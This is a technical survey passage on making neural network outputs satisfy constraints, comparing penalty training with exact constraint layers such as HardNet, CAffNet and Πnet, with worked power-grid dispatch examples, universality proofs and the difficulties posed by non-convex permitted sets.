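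Double precision alone gave no measurable improvement with SOAP, but the quasi-Newton stage needs it. In a separate comparison of ways to balance the parts of the loss, fixed weights gave the lowest error on three of the nine equations, and an adaptive method that evens out the gradients was best on five.

PINNs still fail on some problems. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) modelled high-frequency sound in molten metal. Five kinds of PINN generally failed, even with double precision and a quasi-Newton optimiser, while a shallow network built from polynomials had an error of around 1%. For the third vibration mode of a tuning fork, the polynomial network had an error of 0.0014%, but only with both double precision and the quasi-Newton optimiser. A standard PINN had an error of about 100% with or without them.

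These errors are averages over the domain, so they don't bound the largest violation. Each of these networks also solves one equation with fixed parameters, whereas a surrogate usually has to cover a range of them. *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about earlier benchmarks of SOAP.

### Worst cases in power grids

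In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) measured how penalties affect the largest violation across all permitted combinations of loads. They used the same simplified dispatch problem and worst-case calculation as Venzke and colleagues. Their networks had three hidden layers of 20 units.

They sampled 100,000 load combinations, solved 20% of them, and used another 50% without solutions, so only the penalty applied to those. Three of their penalties covered the generators' limits, using the absolute value, the square and an exponential of the violation respectively. The fourth covered all the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that a schedule satisfies exactly when it is the cheapest permitted one. A separate set of hidden layers predicted the multipliers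 that these conditions include for each constraint.

The table shows generator violations in megawatts. The first number in each pair is the average over test cases, and the second is the proved worst case.

| Penalty | 39 buses | 118 buses | 162 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 / 365 | 0.66 / 572 | 8.65 / 1,725 |
| Absolute value | 0.44 / 265 | 1.57 / 246 | 10.31 / 861 |
| Square | 2.13 / 195 | 0.58 / 209 | 9.05 / 792 |
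| Exponential | 0.90 / 144 | 3.23 / 177 | 1.12 / 672 |
| KKT conditions | 0.92 / 133 | 3.01 / 209 | 5.34 / 696 |

Every penalty reduced the worst-case violation by at least 25%, and the best one for each grid reduced it by more than 60%, but none brought it to zero. On the largest grid, the network could still overload a generator by 672 MW, or 9% of the grid's maximum load.

The square and the exponential did better here than the absolute value, although the absolute value is the exact penalty in the scalar example. The square and the exponential penalise large violations more, which determine the worst case, and small ones less. Training on the largest residual similarly focuses on the worst case.

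Penalties that reduced the worst violation sometimes made ordinary violations more frequent or larger. On the 118-bus grid, the exponential penalty cut the worst generator violation by more than two thirds but raised the average from 0.66 to 3.23 MW. The largest distance from the optimal schedule also rose, from 542% to 658% of a generator's range. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis chose the penalty weights that gave the smallest worst-case generator violation, which partly explains the poorer averages. Training with the penalties took almost three times as long.

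### How penalties compare with constrained training

Penalties work for any constraint with a usable derivative, including nonlinear constraints and rules about slopes. They also add no computation when the trained network runs, because the penalty is only used during training.

Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, found that a squared penalty could match a more elaborate method, which recalculated the Lagrange multipliers at every step and moved the weights towards satisfying the constraints exactly. Their network estimated the positions of 17 body joints from a photograph, subject to six symmetry constraints, such as that the left and right forearms have equal lengths.

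A penalty with the Adam optimiser gave the best results, closely followed by the constrained method with ordinary gradient descent. The constrained methods were 10 to 100 times slower and did not fully satisfy the constraints even on the training data. Each step could include only a small subset of the images, so it could undo the progress of earlier steps. The subsets also produced nearly identical but slightly incompatible constraints. Two such constraints are like almost parallel lines, which may cross very far away, and a step towards the crossing point can make both constraints worse.

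Márquez-Neila and colleagues call their method "hard", but it acts only during training and doesn't correct the network's outputs afterwards. Their result is therefore not evidence against models that enforce constraints on every output.

Later work has made constrained training more attractive. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) reports that a method based on constrained optimisation produced errors several orders of magnitude lower than those of existing PINNs. Ramirez and colleagues recommend simple multiplier updates, which added about 5% to training time in one experiment and less than 2% in another. However, they warn that a network can satisfy a constraint on its training data and still violate it on new inputs, whether it was trained with multipliers or a fixed penalty.

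Building the conservation laws into the climate model of Beucler and colleagues reduced violations far more than a penalty did. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing a constraint directly when its form allows, for instance with an output layer like *HardNet*. They consider penalties better suited to preferences without a clear threshold.

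## Can a network meet constraints exactly and still approximate every permitted function?

A designer who can't accept the violations that penalties leave can use a hard constraint instead, but the network may then be too rigid. For example, the rule that splits demand evenly respects every limit but can be far from the cheapest schedule. A constrained form is universal for its class if, for every continuous target that satisfies the constraint and every tolerance, some network of that form approximates the target within that tolerance.

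### Simple constraints

Multiplying a sigmoid by 100 keeps generator A's output between 0 and 100 MW. To approximate a target f that stays strictly between these limits, a network can learn z = ln(f/(100 − f)), which the scaled sigmoid converts back to f. This z is a continuous function of demand, so the ordinary universal approximation theorem applies to it, and an error of ε in z changes the output by at most 25ε MW. A target that touches a limit must first be shifted towards 50 MW, but the shift can be arbitrarily small. The network can therefore approximate every continuous function that respects the limits, although its output never reaches either limit exactly. An output of 99.99 MW needs z ≈ 9.2, and 100 MW would need an infinite z.

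Softmax turns any list of numbers z₁, …, zₙ into positive shares that add up to one, by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. A network with a softmax output can approximate any continuous function whose values are such shares, because it can learn their logarithms. If the network predicts each generator's share of demand, supply always matches demand and no output is negative. But softmax doesn't enforce capacity limits, so a 90% share of a 150 MW demand would give generator A 135 MW even if it couldn't produce that much.

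For two generators, one formula covers every constraint. Once B = d − A, the limits on both generators allow A to lie anywhere between L = max(0, d − 100) and U = min(100, d), so the designer can set

A = L + (U − L) × sigmoid(z), B = d − A.

The cheapest schedule sets A = U at every demand, so z must always be large. At 150 MW, for example, z = 5 gives A = 99.67 MW. With hundreds of generators and a limit on every line, the permitted schedules form a many-sided shape in hundreds of dimensions, and no such simple formula describes it.

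Computing some outputs from the others enforces equalities, as in the climate network of Beucler and colleagues. Min and Azizan prove that this keeps universality if the designer can solve for the same outputs at every input. Their counterexample is the constraint

x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1.

At x = 0 the first output drops out of the equation, so the equation does not determine it. The same happens to the second output at x = 1. Neither output can therefore be calculated from the equation over the whole range.

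Monotonicity needs a different network design. If the activation function never decreases and the weights are non-negative, the output can't fall when an input rises. The added constants can have any sign. Whether such networks are universal depends on the activation. With ReLU units, they produce only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, however many layers they have. The output of generator A bends downwards at 100 MW. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between two points on its graph, so comparing demands of 50, 100 and 180 MW shows that every such network is wrong by at least 15.4 MW somewhere.

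Sigmoid units remove this obstacle. The weights in the staircase for generator A are rises in the target, so they are all non-negative if the target never falls. Steep sigmoids can replace the staircase's switching units. With several inputs, three hidden layers are enough. Each unit in the first layer switches on when one input passes a grid value. Each unit in the second layer switches on when all the inputs have passed the coordinates of a particular grid point. Each unit in the third layer represents one step of the staircase, and switches on when the inputs have passed any grid point at which the target has reached that step. None of these operations needs a negative weight.

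### Projection onto a convex set

A more general approach takes the raw output of an ordinary network F and moves it to the nearest permitted point. Let P(y) be the point of C(x) nearest to y, which exists and is unique if C(x) is closed, convex and non-empty. This approach works only for constraints on the output at a single input, so it can't enforce monotonicity.

Projection keeps universality. The target f(x) is already permitted, so projecting it changes nothing, and projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. Therefore

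|P(F(x)) − f(x)| = |P(F(x)) − P(f(x))| ≤ |F(x) − f(x)|.

Min and Azizan prove the inequality with a triangle whose corners are the raw output F(x), the corrected output P(F(x)) and the target f(x). Because C(x) is convex, all of it, including the target, lies on or beyond the plane that passes through the corrected output at right angles to the correction, as seen from the raw output. The triangle's angle at the corrected output is therefore at least 90 degrees, so its longest side is the one between the raw output and the target. This means the corrected output is closer to the target than the raw output is.

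The argument applies to each input separately, so it covers both uniform and average error. Distance here means straight-line distance across all the outputs together, so the error in a single output can still grow. If 300 generators are each within 0.5 MW of the target before projection, the proof guarantees only that each is within about 8.7 MW (0.5 × √300) afterwards.

### One formula for several linear constraints

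Finding the nearest point usually takes an optimisation solver, but a single linear constraint a·y ≤ b has an exact formula:

P(y) = y − a × max(0, a·y − b)/|a|².

In an example by Min and Azizan, the first output must be at least x times the second, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, a network that outputs (3, 5) breaks the constraint by 2. Since |a|² is also 2, the formula subtracts (−1, 1) and gives (4, 4).

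HardNet, the design that Min and Azizan propose, extends this to several constraints of the form l(x) ≤ M(x)y ≤ u(x), where each row of the matrix M defines one limited quantity. The correction is

P(y) = y + M⁺[max(0, l − My) − max(0, My − u)], with M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

M times its pseudoinverse M⁺ is the identity matrix, so the correction moves each violated quantity exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged. For the generators at d = 150, the rows of M could represent A + B, with both bounds equal to 150, and A, with bounds of 0 and 100. If the raw output is (100.4, 50.2), the total is 0.6 MW too high and A is 0.4 MW too high. The only change that removes exactly these excesses is to subtract 0.4 from A and 0.2 from B, which gives (100, 50).

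HardNet does not always return the nearest permitted point. Suppose the limits are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (1.1, −20). This output breaks only the first limit, and the nearest permitted point is (1, −20). But HardNet also keeps y₁ + 0.01y₂ at 0.9, which means raising y₂ from −20 to −10. When two rows are almost parallel, a small correction to one quantity can require a large change in another.

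Min and Azizan bound this effect. The target satisfies My ≤ u, so the amount by which the raw output exceeds u can't be larger than M times the network's error. The pseudoinverse converts that excess into a correction. Adding the same bound for the lower limits gives

|P(y) − f| ≤ (1 + 2‖M⁺‖‖M‖) × |y − f|,

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. If M varies continuously over a compact domain, the factor in brackets has a maximum K. A raw network with error ε/K then gives a corrected error of at most ε, so HardNet is universal for targets that satisfy the constraints. With the two rows above, K is about 6.2, and a final error of 1 MW requires a raw error of about 0.16 MW.

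The formula requires the rows of M to be linearly independent (full row rank), because otherwise MMᵀ has no inverse. M can therefore have at most as many rows as the network has outputs. The two rows for the generators leave out the limits on B, so at d = 80 a raw output of (80.5, −0.5) would pass unchanged. Adding B as a third row would make the rows dependent, since the A + B row is the sum of the other two.

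With two generators, the designer can avoid the third row by using L and U as the limits on A. The correction then turns (80.5, −0.5) into (80, 0). This doesn't work with three generators, because eliminating the third generator leaves limits on A, on B and on A + B, which makes three rows for two outputs.

### How HardNet performed

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on three problems. They compared it with an unconstrained network, a network trained with a squared penalty, and DC3, which reduces violations by taking gradient steps on the output.

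In the piecewise problem, a function of one input between −2 and 2 had to stay above or below a different curve on each part of the range. In the optimisation problem, networks learned to minimise a non-convex function of 100 variables subject to 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, just few enough constraints for HardNet's formula to apply. The control problem was to steer a simulated vehicle around two elliptical obstacles, with control barrier functions limiting its commands. Lower values are better in every column. Violations in the control problem are totals over the vehicle's path.

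| Method | Piecewise: mean squared error | Piecewise: largest violation | Optimisation: objective | Optimisation: largest violation | Control: cost | Control: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | – | – | −14.28 | 0 | 948.32 | 0 |
| Unconstrained network | 1.85 | 3.16 | −27.43 | 15.1 | 421.92 | 157.62 |
| Network with penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | −13.13 | 0.4 | 480.10 | 6.92 |
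| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 480.21 | 6.86 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | −14.10 | 0 | 518.85 | 0 |

HardNet was much more accurate in the piecewise experiment because the 50 training samples came only from inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, while the test covered the whole range. Outside that interval, the constraints were the only information about the function, and only HardNet enforced them there. When the samples covered the whole range, HardNet's error was 0.06, against 0.04 for the unconstrained network and 0.05 for the network with a penalty. The other methods still broke the constraints, by up to 0.48 for DC3 and about 0.7 for the unconstrained and penalty networks.

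In the optimisation problem, the unconstrained network has a better objective value than the solver only because its answers break the constraints. HardNet came within about 1.3% of the solver's objective value. It took 6.7 milliseconds to run on the test set, compared with 1,182 milliseconds for the solver and 0.4 for the network trained with a penalty. Training HardNet took 1,344 seconds, about 17 times as long as training with a penalty.

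Satisfying the constraints exactly raised the objective that the vehicle's path was meant to minimise. The objective was 518.85 for HardNet, about 8% higher than the 480.10 for the network with a penalty. In a plotted example, the penalised network also appeared to avoid the obstacles, but the constraints require more caution than just not touching them. The conventional method had a much higher objective because it only adjusts a given controller at each moment instead of optimising the whole path.

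### More constraints than outputs

A power grid must balance supply and demand and keep every generator and line within its limits, so it usually has too many constraints for HardNet. Zhao and colleagues designed CAffNet to accept any number of linear constraints. If the raw output breaks a constraint, CAffNet goes through every combination that contains no more constraints than there are outputs, and for each one finds a point where all its constraints hold with equality. It discards the points that break any other constraint and picks the one closest to the raw output from those that remain. At least one point always remains if the feasible set is non-empty.

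Suppose the generators must meet a demand of d = 150 and the raw output is (100.4, 50.2). Enforcing only the balance gives (100.1, 49.9), which overloads A. Enforcing only A's limit gives (100, 50.2), which exceeds demand. Enforcing both gives (100, 50), which satisfies every constraint, including B's limits. When a combination of constraints allows more than one point, a second trained network selects a point on the edge or face they define. Zhao and colleagues prove that this design is also universal.

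On an optimisation problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities, HardNet broke almost every equality, by up to about 0.014 in a typical case, while CAffNet broke none. But CAffNet took 1,298 milliseconds for the 1,000 test cases, compared with 1.76 for HardNet. Written as inequalities, the problem has 11 constraints, which form 1,023 combinations of up to five. A reduced version with fewer combinations took 714 milliseconds. For 300 generators with two limits each, there are about 10¹⁷⁹ combinations of 300 limits, so this approach suits only small problems. CAffNet's output can also jump when two candidate points are equally close, which matters if it controls a machine.

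*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* avoids the combinations by preparing a safe answer in advance. One network, the task network, aims for accuracy, and a simple formula corrects its output to satisfy the equalities. A second model, the safe network, is a linear function of the input that satisfies all the constraints for every permitted input. An optimisation before deployment finds the linear function with the most room to spare in the worst case. The final output is the blend

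(1 − α) × task output + α × safe output,

with the smallest α that satisfies every inequality.

Splitting demand evenly is such a safe rule for the two generators. At d = 150, it gives (75, 75). If the task network's output after the balance correction is (100.1, 49.9), then α = 0.1/25.1, or about 0.004, and the blend is (100, 50).

The universality theorem in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* assumes a family of safe rules that together cover every permitted output. The linear rules that the method computes don't, because no linear rule that is safe at every demand sets A above 88.5 MW at d = 150. A simpler argument still works for the generators. If the safe rule always has room s to spare and the task output breaks no limit by more than e, then α is at most e/(e + s), so the correction shrinks as e shrinks. The even split always leaves at least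 10 MW of room, so an accurate task network stays accurate after blending.

In tests on five grids with 14 to 200 buses, the blend broke no constraints, and its schedules cost an average of 0% to 1.27% more than the cheapest ones. Schedules from the linear rule alone cost 9–31% more. The blend took 2.1 to 2.5 milliseconds per case. A commercial solver was faster on the three smallest grids and on a small portfolio problem, but it took 4.4 milliseconds on the 118-bus grid and 5.5 on the 200-bus grid. These cases used the simplified linear dispatch problem, which solvers handle quickly, so a surrogate saves less time here than on problems that take a solver seconds or minutes.

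### Exact projection with an iterative solver

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) again uses the nearest permitted point, which it computes with a specialised solver. Its layer accepts linear equalities and inequalities, limits on the length of a vector, and many other convex constraints, all of which may depend on the input. The solver splits the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto, and uses these projections repeatedly in the iterative Douglas–Rachford algorithm.

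A simpler method, alternating projections, shows why the number of steps matters. For a starting schedule of (100.4, 50.2) at d = 150, the nearest schedule that matches demand is (100.1, 49.9). Cutting A back to its limit gives (100, 49.9), and matching demand again gives (100.05, 49.95). Each further round halves A's overload, but no finite number of rounds removes it.

The algorithm that Grontas and colleagues use takes different steps but has the same limitation. Its output satisfies the equalities after any number of steps, up to rounding, but may still break an inequality slightly. More steps make this violation as small as required, so the inequalities are guaranteed only to within a tolerance, as with a conventional solver.

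At the end of the iteration, another step would change nothing. Differentiating this condition gives the gradient, so the layer does not need to store all its steps for training. In tests with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, Grontas and colleagues counted an answer as optimal if its largest constraint violation was at most 0.001 and its objective value was at most 5% above the solver's. Πnet met both criteria in the vast majority of cases. A similar network with a general-purpose solver as its last layer took about 14 hours to train on the larger problems.

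### Staying inside the boundary

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* starts from a fixed point c inside a convex set. For a raw output u outside the set, let q(u) be the point where the straight line from c to u crosses the boundary. For u inside the set, q(u) is u itself. The layer outputs

p(u) = c + r(|u − c|²) × (q(u) − c),

where r rises smoothly from a small positive number towards 1 but never reaches it. Different raw outputs always give different final outputs, and every point strictly inside the set is the output for some u. To approximate a permitted target, a designer can therefore shrink it slightly into the interior and let the network learn the corresponding raw outputs, which proves universality.

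The layer also changes raw outputs that were already permitted. With generator A's limits, c = 50 and r(ρ) = 0.1 + 0.9ρ/(ρ + 2500), which is one of the paper's suggested forms, the layer turns a raw output of 100 into 77.5 and a raw output of 550 into 99.55. The designer therefore has to train the network with the layer in place and can't add the layer afterwards. The output never exactly equals the limit, so the network can only approximate an optimum that lies there, such as the cheapest schedule.

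*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* tests the method on a portfolio of 11 assets, with each asset capped at 25%. The soft-radial layer achieved a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN, a layer that moves infeasible outputs along the ray to the boundary itself. Orthogonal projection scored 0.44 and an adapted HardNet 0.46. The soft-radial layer took 0.76 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 for orthogonal projection. If the constraints vary with the input, the layer may need a new interior point for each input.

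An ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, allows another approach. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, describe the permitted outputs as those with g(u) = (u − v)ᵀS(u − v) ≤ 1, where v is the centre and the matrix S sets the shape. The layer starts at the centre and repeats the step

u ← u − γ[u − y + 2m × g(u)ᵏ⁻¹ × S(u − v)],

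where y is the raw output. The term u − y pulls the point towards the raw output, and the last term pushes it back towards the centre, most strongly near the boundary. Findeisen and colleagues give a rule for choosing m and the step size γ that keeps the point inside the ellipsoid after every step. They can also calculate, without knowing the exact projection, how far from it the point can be. That bound approaches zero as the raw output approaches the ellipsoid, so an accurate network remains accurate after the correction.

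The layer limited the acceleration of a simulated drone. The average distance between its output and the exact projection fell from 1.4 m/s² after one step to 0.1 m/s² after ten. The whole controller took 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor. For raw outputs far outside an elongated ellipsoid, the error was still shrinking slowly after 100 steps, but the layer's output was always permitted.

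### Correcting a range of predictions

*End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProbHardE2E, which corrects a whole probability distribution because forecasts often include their own uncertainty. The method predicts a mean and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the outputs are and how their errors vary together, and then projects both. The projection has a single formula for linear equalities but needs a solver for convex inequalities. The method also accepts nonlinear equalities, which usually define a non-convex set.

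One version of the projection, used in ProbHardE2E, corrects the least certain outputs the most. Suppose a network predicts (90.4, 60.2) at d = 150, with independent errors, and the variance for B is three times that for A. The projection removes the 0.6 MW excess by subtracting 0.15 MW from A and 0.45 MW from B. Training with ProbHardE2E took about twice as long as training without the constraint. Methods that project many random samples at each training step took three to five times as long as ProbHardE2E.

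The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Constraints | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, with no more independent rows than outputs | Exact | Can magnify errors when rows are almost parallel |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear constraints | Exact | Number of combinations, possible jumps |
| Decision rules | Linear | Exact | Needs a safe rule for the whole input domain |
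| Πnet | Convex | Equalities exact, inequalities to a tolerance | Repeated solver steps |
| Soft-radial projection | Convex, best suited to a fixed set | Exact, strictly inside | Never reaches the boundary |
| Polynomial layer | One ellipsoid | Exact after every step | Slow convergence for distant raw outputs |
| ProbHardE2E | Linear equalities, nonlinear equalities, convex inequalities | Exact for linear equalities, otherwise to solver accuracy | About twice the training time |

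"Exact" here ignores the rounding of ordinary computer arithmetic.

### When the correction blocks learning

A projection can stop a network from learning. Suppose the correct output for a generator is 90 MW, but the raw output is 105 MW and the projection cuts it to the 100 MW limit. Changing the raw output to 104 or 106 MW would still give 100 MW, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw output is zero. Training on this example then doesn't lower the raw output, even though the final output is 10 MW too high.

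Min and Azizan show that the gradient in HardNet vanishes if the desired change in the output lies entirely in directions that the violated rows control. If there are as many rows as outputs and the raw output violates every row, the gradient is always zero. In a small experiment, a network trained on one data point got stuck this way. Adding a second data point freed it, because the outputs for both points depend on the same weights. A larger step size also freed it. Designers can also train without the layer at first, as Min and Azizan did for 100 passes through the data in the optimisation problem.

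The soft-radial layer's gradients are nonzero almost everywhere, but they become very small far outside the set. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* attributes the weak results of orthogonal projection to lost gradients. In a second test, which assigned vehicles to city zones, orthogonal projection served 72% of demand and the soft-radial layer served 84%. But RAYEN and HardNet also reached 84%, even though they can lose gradients too, so lost gradients don't always hurt the final result. Findeisen and colleagues added a small term to the loss that compares the raw output with the desired one, which gives the network a gradient even where the layer blocks the main one.

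### When no output is permitted

The guarantees assume that every input has at least one permitted output. If demand rises to 210 MW, the two generators can't meet it within their limits. In HardNet, the limits L and U would then require A to be at least 110 MW and at most 100 MW. For a raw output of (105, 105), the correction for the lower limit adds 5 MW to A and the correction for the upper limit subtracts 5 MW. The corrections cancel, so HardNet returns the schedule unchanged, with both generators overloaded and no warning.

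Comparing L and U would detect this case, but with many constraints, checking whether any permitted output exists can require a solver. The decision-rule method can detect the problem before deployment, because its search for a safe rule fails if some permitted input has no solution. The search can also fail when every permitted input has a solution but no single linear rule works for all of them, so a failure does not prove that the feasible set is empty. In either case, someone has to decide what the system should do instead, such as reduce demand.

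### Permitted outputs can still be wrong

A constraint layer corrects only the errors that break a constraint. Suppose a network is exact except for a narrow spike at a demand of 150.5 MW, where it correctly sets B to 50.5 MW but sets A to 80 MW instead of 100. Projection restores the balance by adding 10 MW to each generator, so A supplies 90 MW and B supplies 60.5 MW. This schedule satisfies every limit, but B, the more expensive generator, supplies 10 MW that A could have supplied more cheaply.

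The drone experiment by Findeisen and colleagues is a more extreme case. Before training, every flight without the safety layer hit a wall. With the layer, no flight hit a wall, but none reached its goal. After training on 10,000 examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights when training included the layer, but in only 60 when the researchers added it afterwards. In one maze, adding the layer afterwards made the drone stop. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept outputting the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. With more training data, however, the drone reached its goal in 102 flights with the layer added afterwards and in 96 with the layer included in training.

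Zhao and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added CAffNet's correction to an already trained robot controller. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. When they included the correction in training, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision.

Obeying a physical law exactly doesn't guarantee a more accurate prediction either. Utkarsh and colleagues trained networks to solve four differential equations with a conservation law. For the porous medium equation, which describes gas spreading through a material such as soil, both versions of ProbHardE2E satisfied the law exactly. Their mean squared errors were 9.0 and 9.6 (in units of 10⁻⁵), compared with 7.9 for the unconstrained network. On a harder problem with a sharp moving front, the better version reduced the error from 425 to 186. The projection proof is consistent with the higher error on the first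 equation because it compares the same network before and after the correction, while training through the layer produces a different network, which can be less accurate.

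## What if the permitted outputs do not form a convex set?

The proof that projection preserves accuracy requires a convex set, in which the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted. Many constraints do not give a convex set. Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle 2 metres wide in the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A network outputs y, the vehicle's position as it passes, measured in metres to the right of the centre line. If we treat the vehicle as a point, the permitted values run from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Both −1 and 1 are permitted, but at their average, 0, the vehicle would hit the obstacle.

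Training can produce this average. If half the examples for some situation pass at −1 and half at 1, the output with the smallest mean squared error is 0.

The problem remains even with perfect data. The shortest route passes on the left for a vehicle that starts left of centre and on the right for one that starts right of centre. A network with a continuous activation function is a continuous function of its input. If it outputs −1 for one starting position and 1 for another, it must output every value in between at some position between those two, and some of those values cause collisions. A larger network can narrow the range of starting positions that lead to collisions but can't eliminate it. Always passing on the right would be continuous and safe, but it would make some routes longer.

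*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) shows this with a quadcopter and a spherical obstacle. As the starting height changes, the best path switches from above the obstacle to below it. Near the switch, a single network predicted a path that violated the obstacle constraint. A mixture of experts, which divides the task among several networks, reproduced the switch, but its path still grazed the obstacle. The paper therefore recommends a safety margin or a separate collision-avoidance step.

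### The nearest permitted point can jump

Moving every output to the nearest permitted point prevents the collision. An output of 0.01 becomes 1 and an output of −0.01 becomes −1, so a change of 2 centimetres in the raw output moves the vehicle by 2 metres. An output of 0 is equally near to 1 and −1. Kratsios and colleagues cite a 1935 theorem by Theodore Motzkin, which implies that whenever a closed set is not convex, some point outside it has more than one nearest point in the set.

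Projection can still preserve accuracy. Let P(y) be any permitted point nearest to y. The target f(x) is permitted, so P(F(x)) is at least as close to the raw output F(x) as f(x) is. Therefore

|P(F(x)) − f(x)| ≤ |P(F(x)) − F(x)| + |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ 2|F(x) − f(x)|.

Projection onto a convex set never increases the error, and projection onto any other closed set at most doubles it. But finding the nearest point of a complicated non-convex set can be as hard as solving the original problem. A small change in the input can also make the projection jump, which is a risk because a controller that reads a noisy sensor many times a second could swerve from one side to the other.

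### When no continuous choice exists

A different correction doesn't always remove the jump. Suppose a network has to output a direction, given as a point on a circle of radius 1. Dividing the raw output by its length gives the nearest point on the circle, except at the centre, where all points on the circle are equally near. No other correction avoids a jump, because no continuous map sends the whole disc to the circle while leaving every point on the circle where it is.

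To see why, suppose there were such a map and apply it to a circle of radius r around the centre. For r = 1, the result goes around the rim once. As r shrinks to 0, the result changes continuously and ends as a single point, which goes around zero times. The number of turns is always a whole number, so it can't change gradually from 1 to 0.

When the permitted outputs do not form a convex set, there may be no continuous network that satisfies the constraint everywhere, even if every input has a permitted output. Suppose a robot in a round room has to choose a point on the wall. It may choose any point while it is away from the wall, but when it touches the wall it must choose the point it is touching. A continuous rule would map the disc to its rim while leaving every rim point fixed, which is impossible. Every network with a continuous activation therefore breaks the constraint at some positions,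 regardless of its size or training.

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related argument about controllers. In this argument, vehicles start from every point of a ring around an obstacle and all drive to the same destination. If the controller and the vehicles' motion are continuous, the ring deforms continuously. The ring can't shrink to the destination without crossing the obstacle, so at least one vehicle hits the obstacle.

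Sometimes changing what the network outputs avoids the problem. A network can output an angle θ, which a fixed step converts to (cos θ, sin θ), so the result is always on the unit circle. If the inputs fill a box, this method can approximate any continuous map from the inputs to the circle, because any such map can be described by an angle that varies continuously with the input.

### Choosing a permitted point at random

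Kratsios and colleagues found a more general solution. They begin with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformer networks:

1. Store N permitted points Y₁, …, Y_N.
2. For each input, let an ordinary network compute N scores, and use softmax to turn them into weights.
3. Output the weighted average of the stored points.

If the permitted set is convex, an average of permitted points is also permitted, so the output satisfies the constraint whatever the scores are. Kratsios and colleagues prove that this form is also universal for a compact convex set.

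If the vehicle's model stored −1 and 1 and weighted them equally, it would output 0, which is not permitted. For sets that are not convex, Kratsios and colleagues therefore treat the weights as probabilities and draw one of the stored points instead of averaging them. Every draw is permitted, and the theorem covers any compact set. As the vehicle's starting position moves from left to right, the probability of passing on the right can rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1, even though no continuous path of permitted points connects the two sides.

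The theorem measures closeness with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. When the target is a single point f(x), this distance equals the average distance between the drawn point and f(x). For any sufficiently smooth target whose values are all permitted, some network keeps this average below a chosen tolerance ε at every input.

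A single draw can still be far from the target. If the target is 1 metre and the network draws −1 metre 1% of the time, the average distance from the target is only 0.02 metres, but one vehicle in a hundred passes on the other side of the obstacle. Passing on that side is safe if the network draws once per obstacle, but may not be if it draws again when the vehicle is halfway past.

A second theorem covers targets that jump, such as the shorter route around the obstacle. It guarantees an average distance of at most ε except on a set of inputs with probability at most ε. Even for those inputs, every draw is permitted. Both theorems require the permitted set to be the same for every input. Constraints that vary with the input hold only approximately.

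The network may have to be very large, because the stored points must cover the permitted set closely. With m outputs, the bound on the number of scores grows like (1/ε)^(m/s). In general s is 1, but it is larger if the permitted set lies in a smooth space of only about m^(1/s) dimensions. With ten outputs and s = 1, reducing ε tenfold multiplies the bound by ten billion. If the permitted set lies in a smooth space of about three dimensions, s is about 2 and the factor is about 100,000.

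Kratsios and colleagues tested the method on 500 random functions with 1,000 inputs and values on a sphere in three dimensions. They used the Fréchet mean to get one answer from the probabilities. This is the point on the sphere with the smallest weighted average squared distance, measured along the surface, to the stored points.

| Model | Average distance from the sphere | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
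| Ordinary network | 0.274 | 0.384 |
| Transformer (weighted average) | 0.822 | 0.334 |
| Probabilistic transformer | 0.000 | 0.657 |

The weighted averages mostly fell inside the hollow sphere. The errors suggest that none of the models learned much. If the error is an average over the three coordinates, a model that always output the centre of a sphere of radius 1 would have an error of about 0.33, and one that output random points on the sphere would have an error of about 0.67. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method enforces the constraint, but not that it stays accurate. In a test with noisy data on a curve in the plane, the probabilistic model's error was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for an ordinary network whose outputs were on average 0.66 from the curve.

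### Completing and correcting an output

Practical methods usually correct a single output instead of drawing one at random. In *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), a baseline in the HardNet tests, the network predicts some of the outputs and the equalities determine the rest, as in B = d − A. If the equalities are nonlinear, Newton's method solves them. DC3 then takes gradient steps that reduce the squared violation of the inequalities while keeping the equalities satisfied. These steps are guaranteed to converge to a permitted output only if the constraints are linear.

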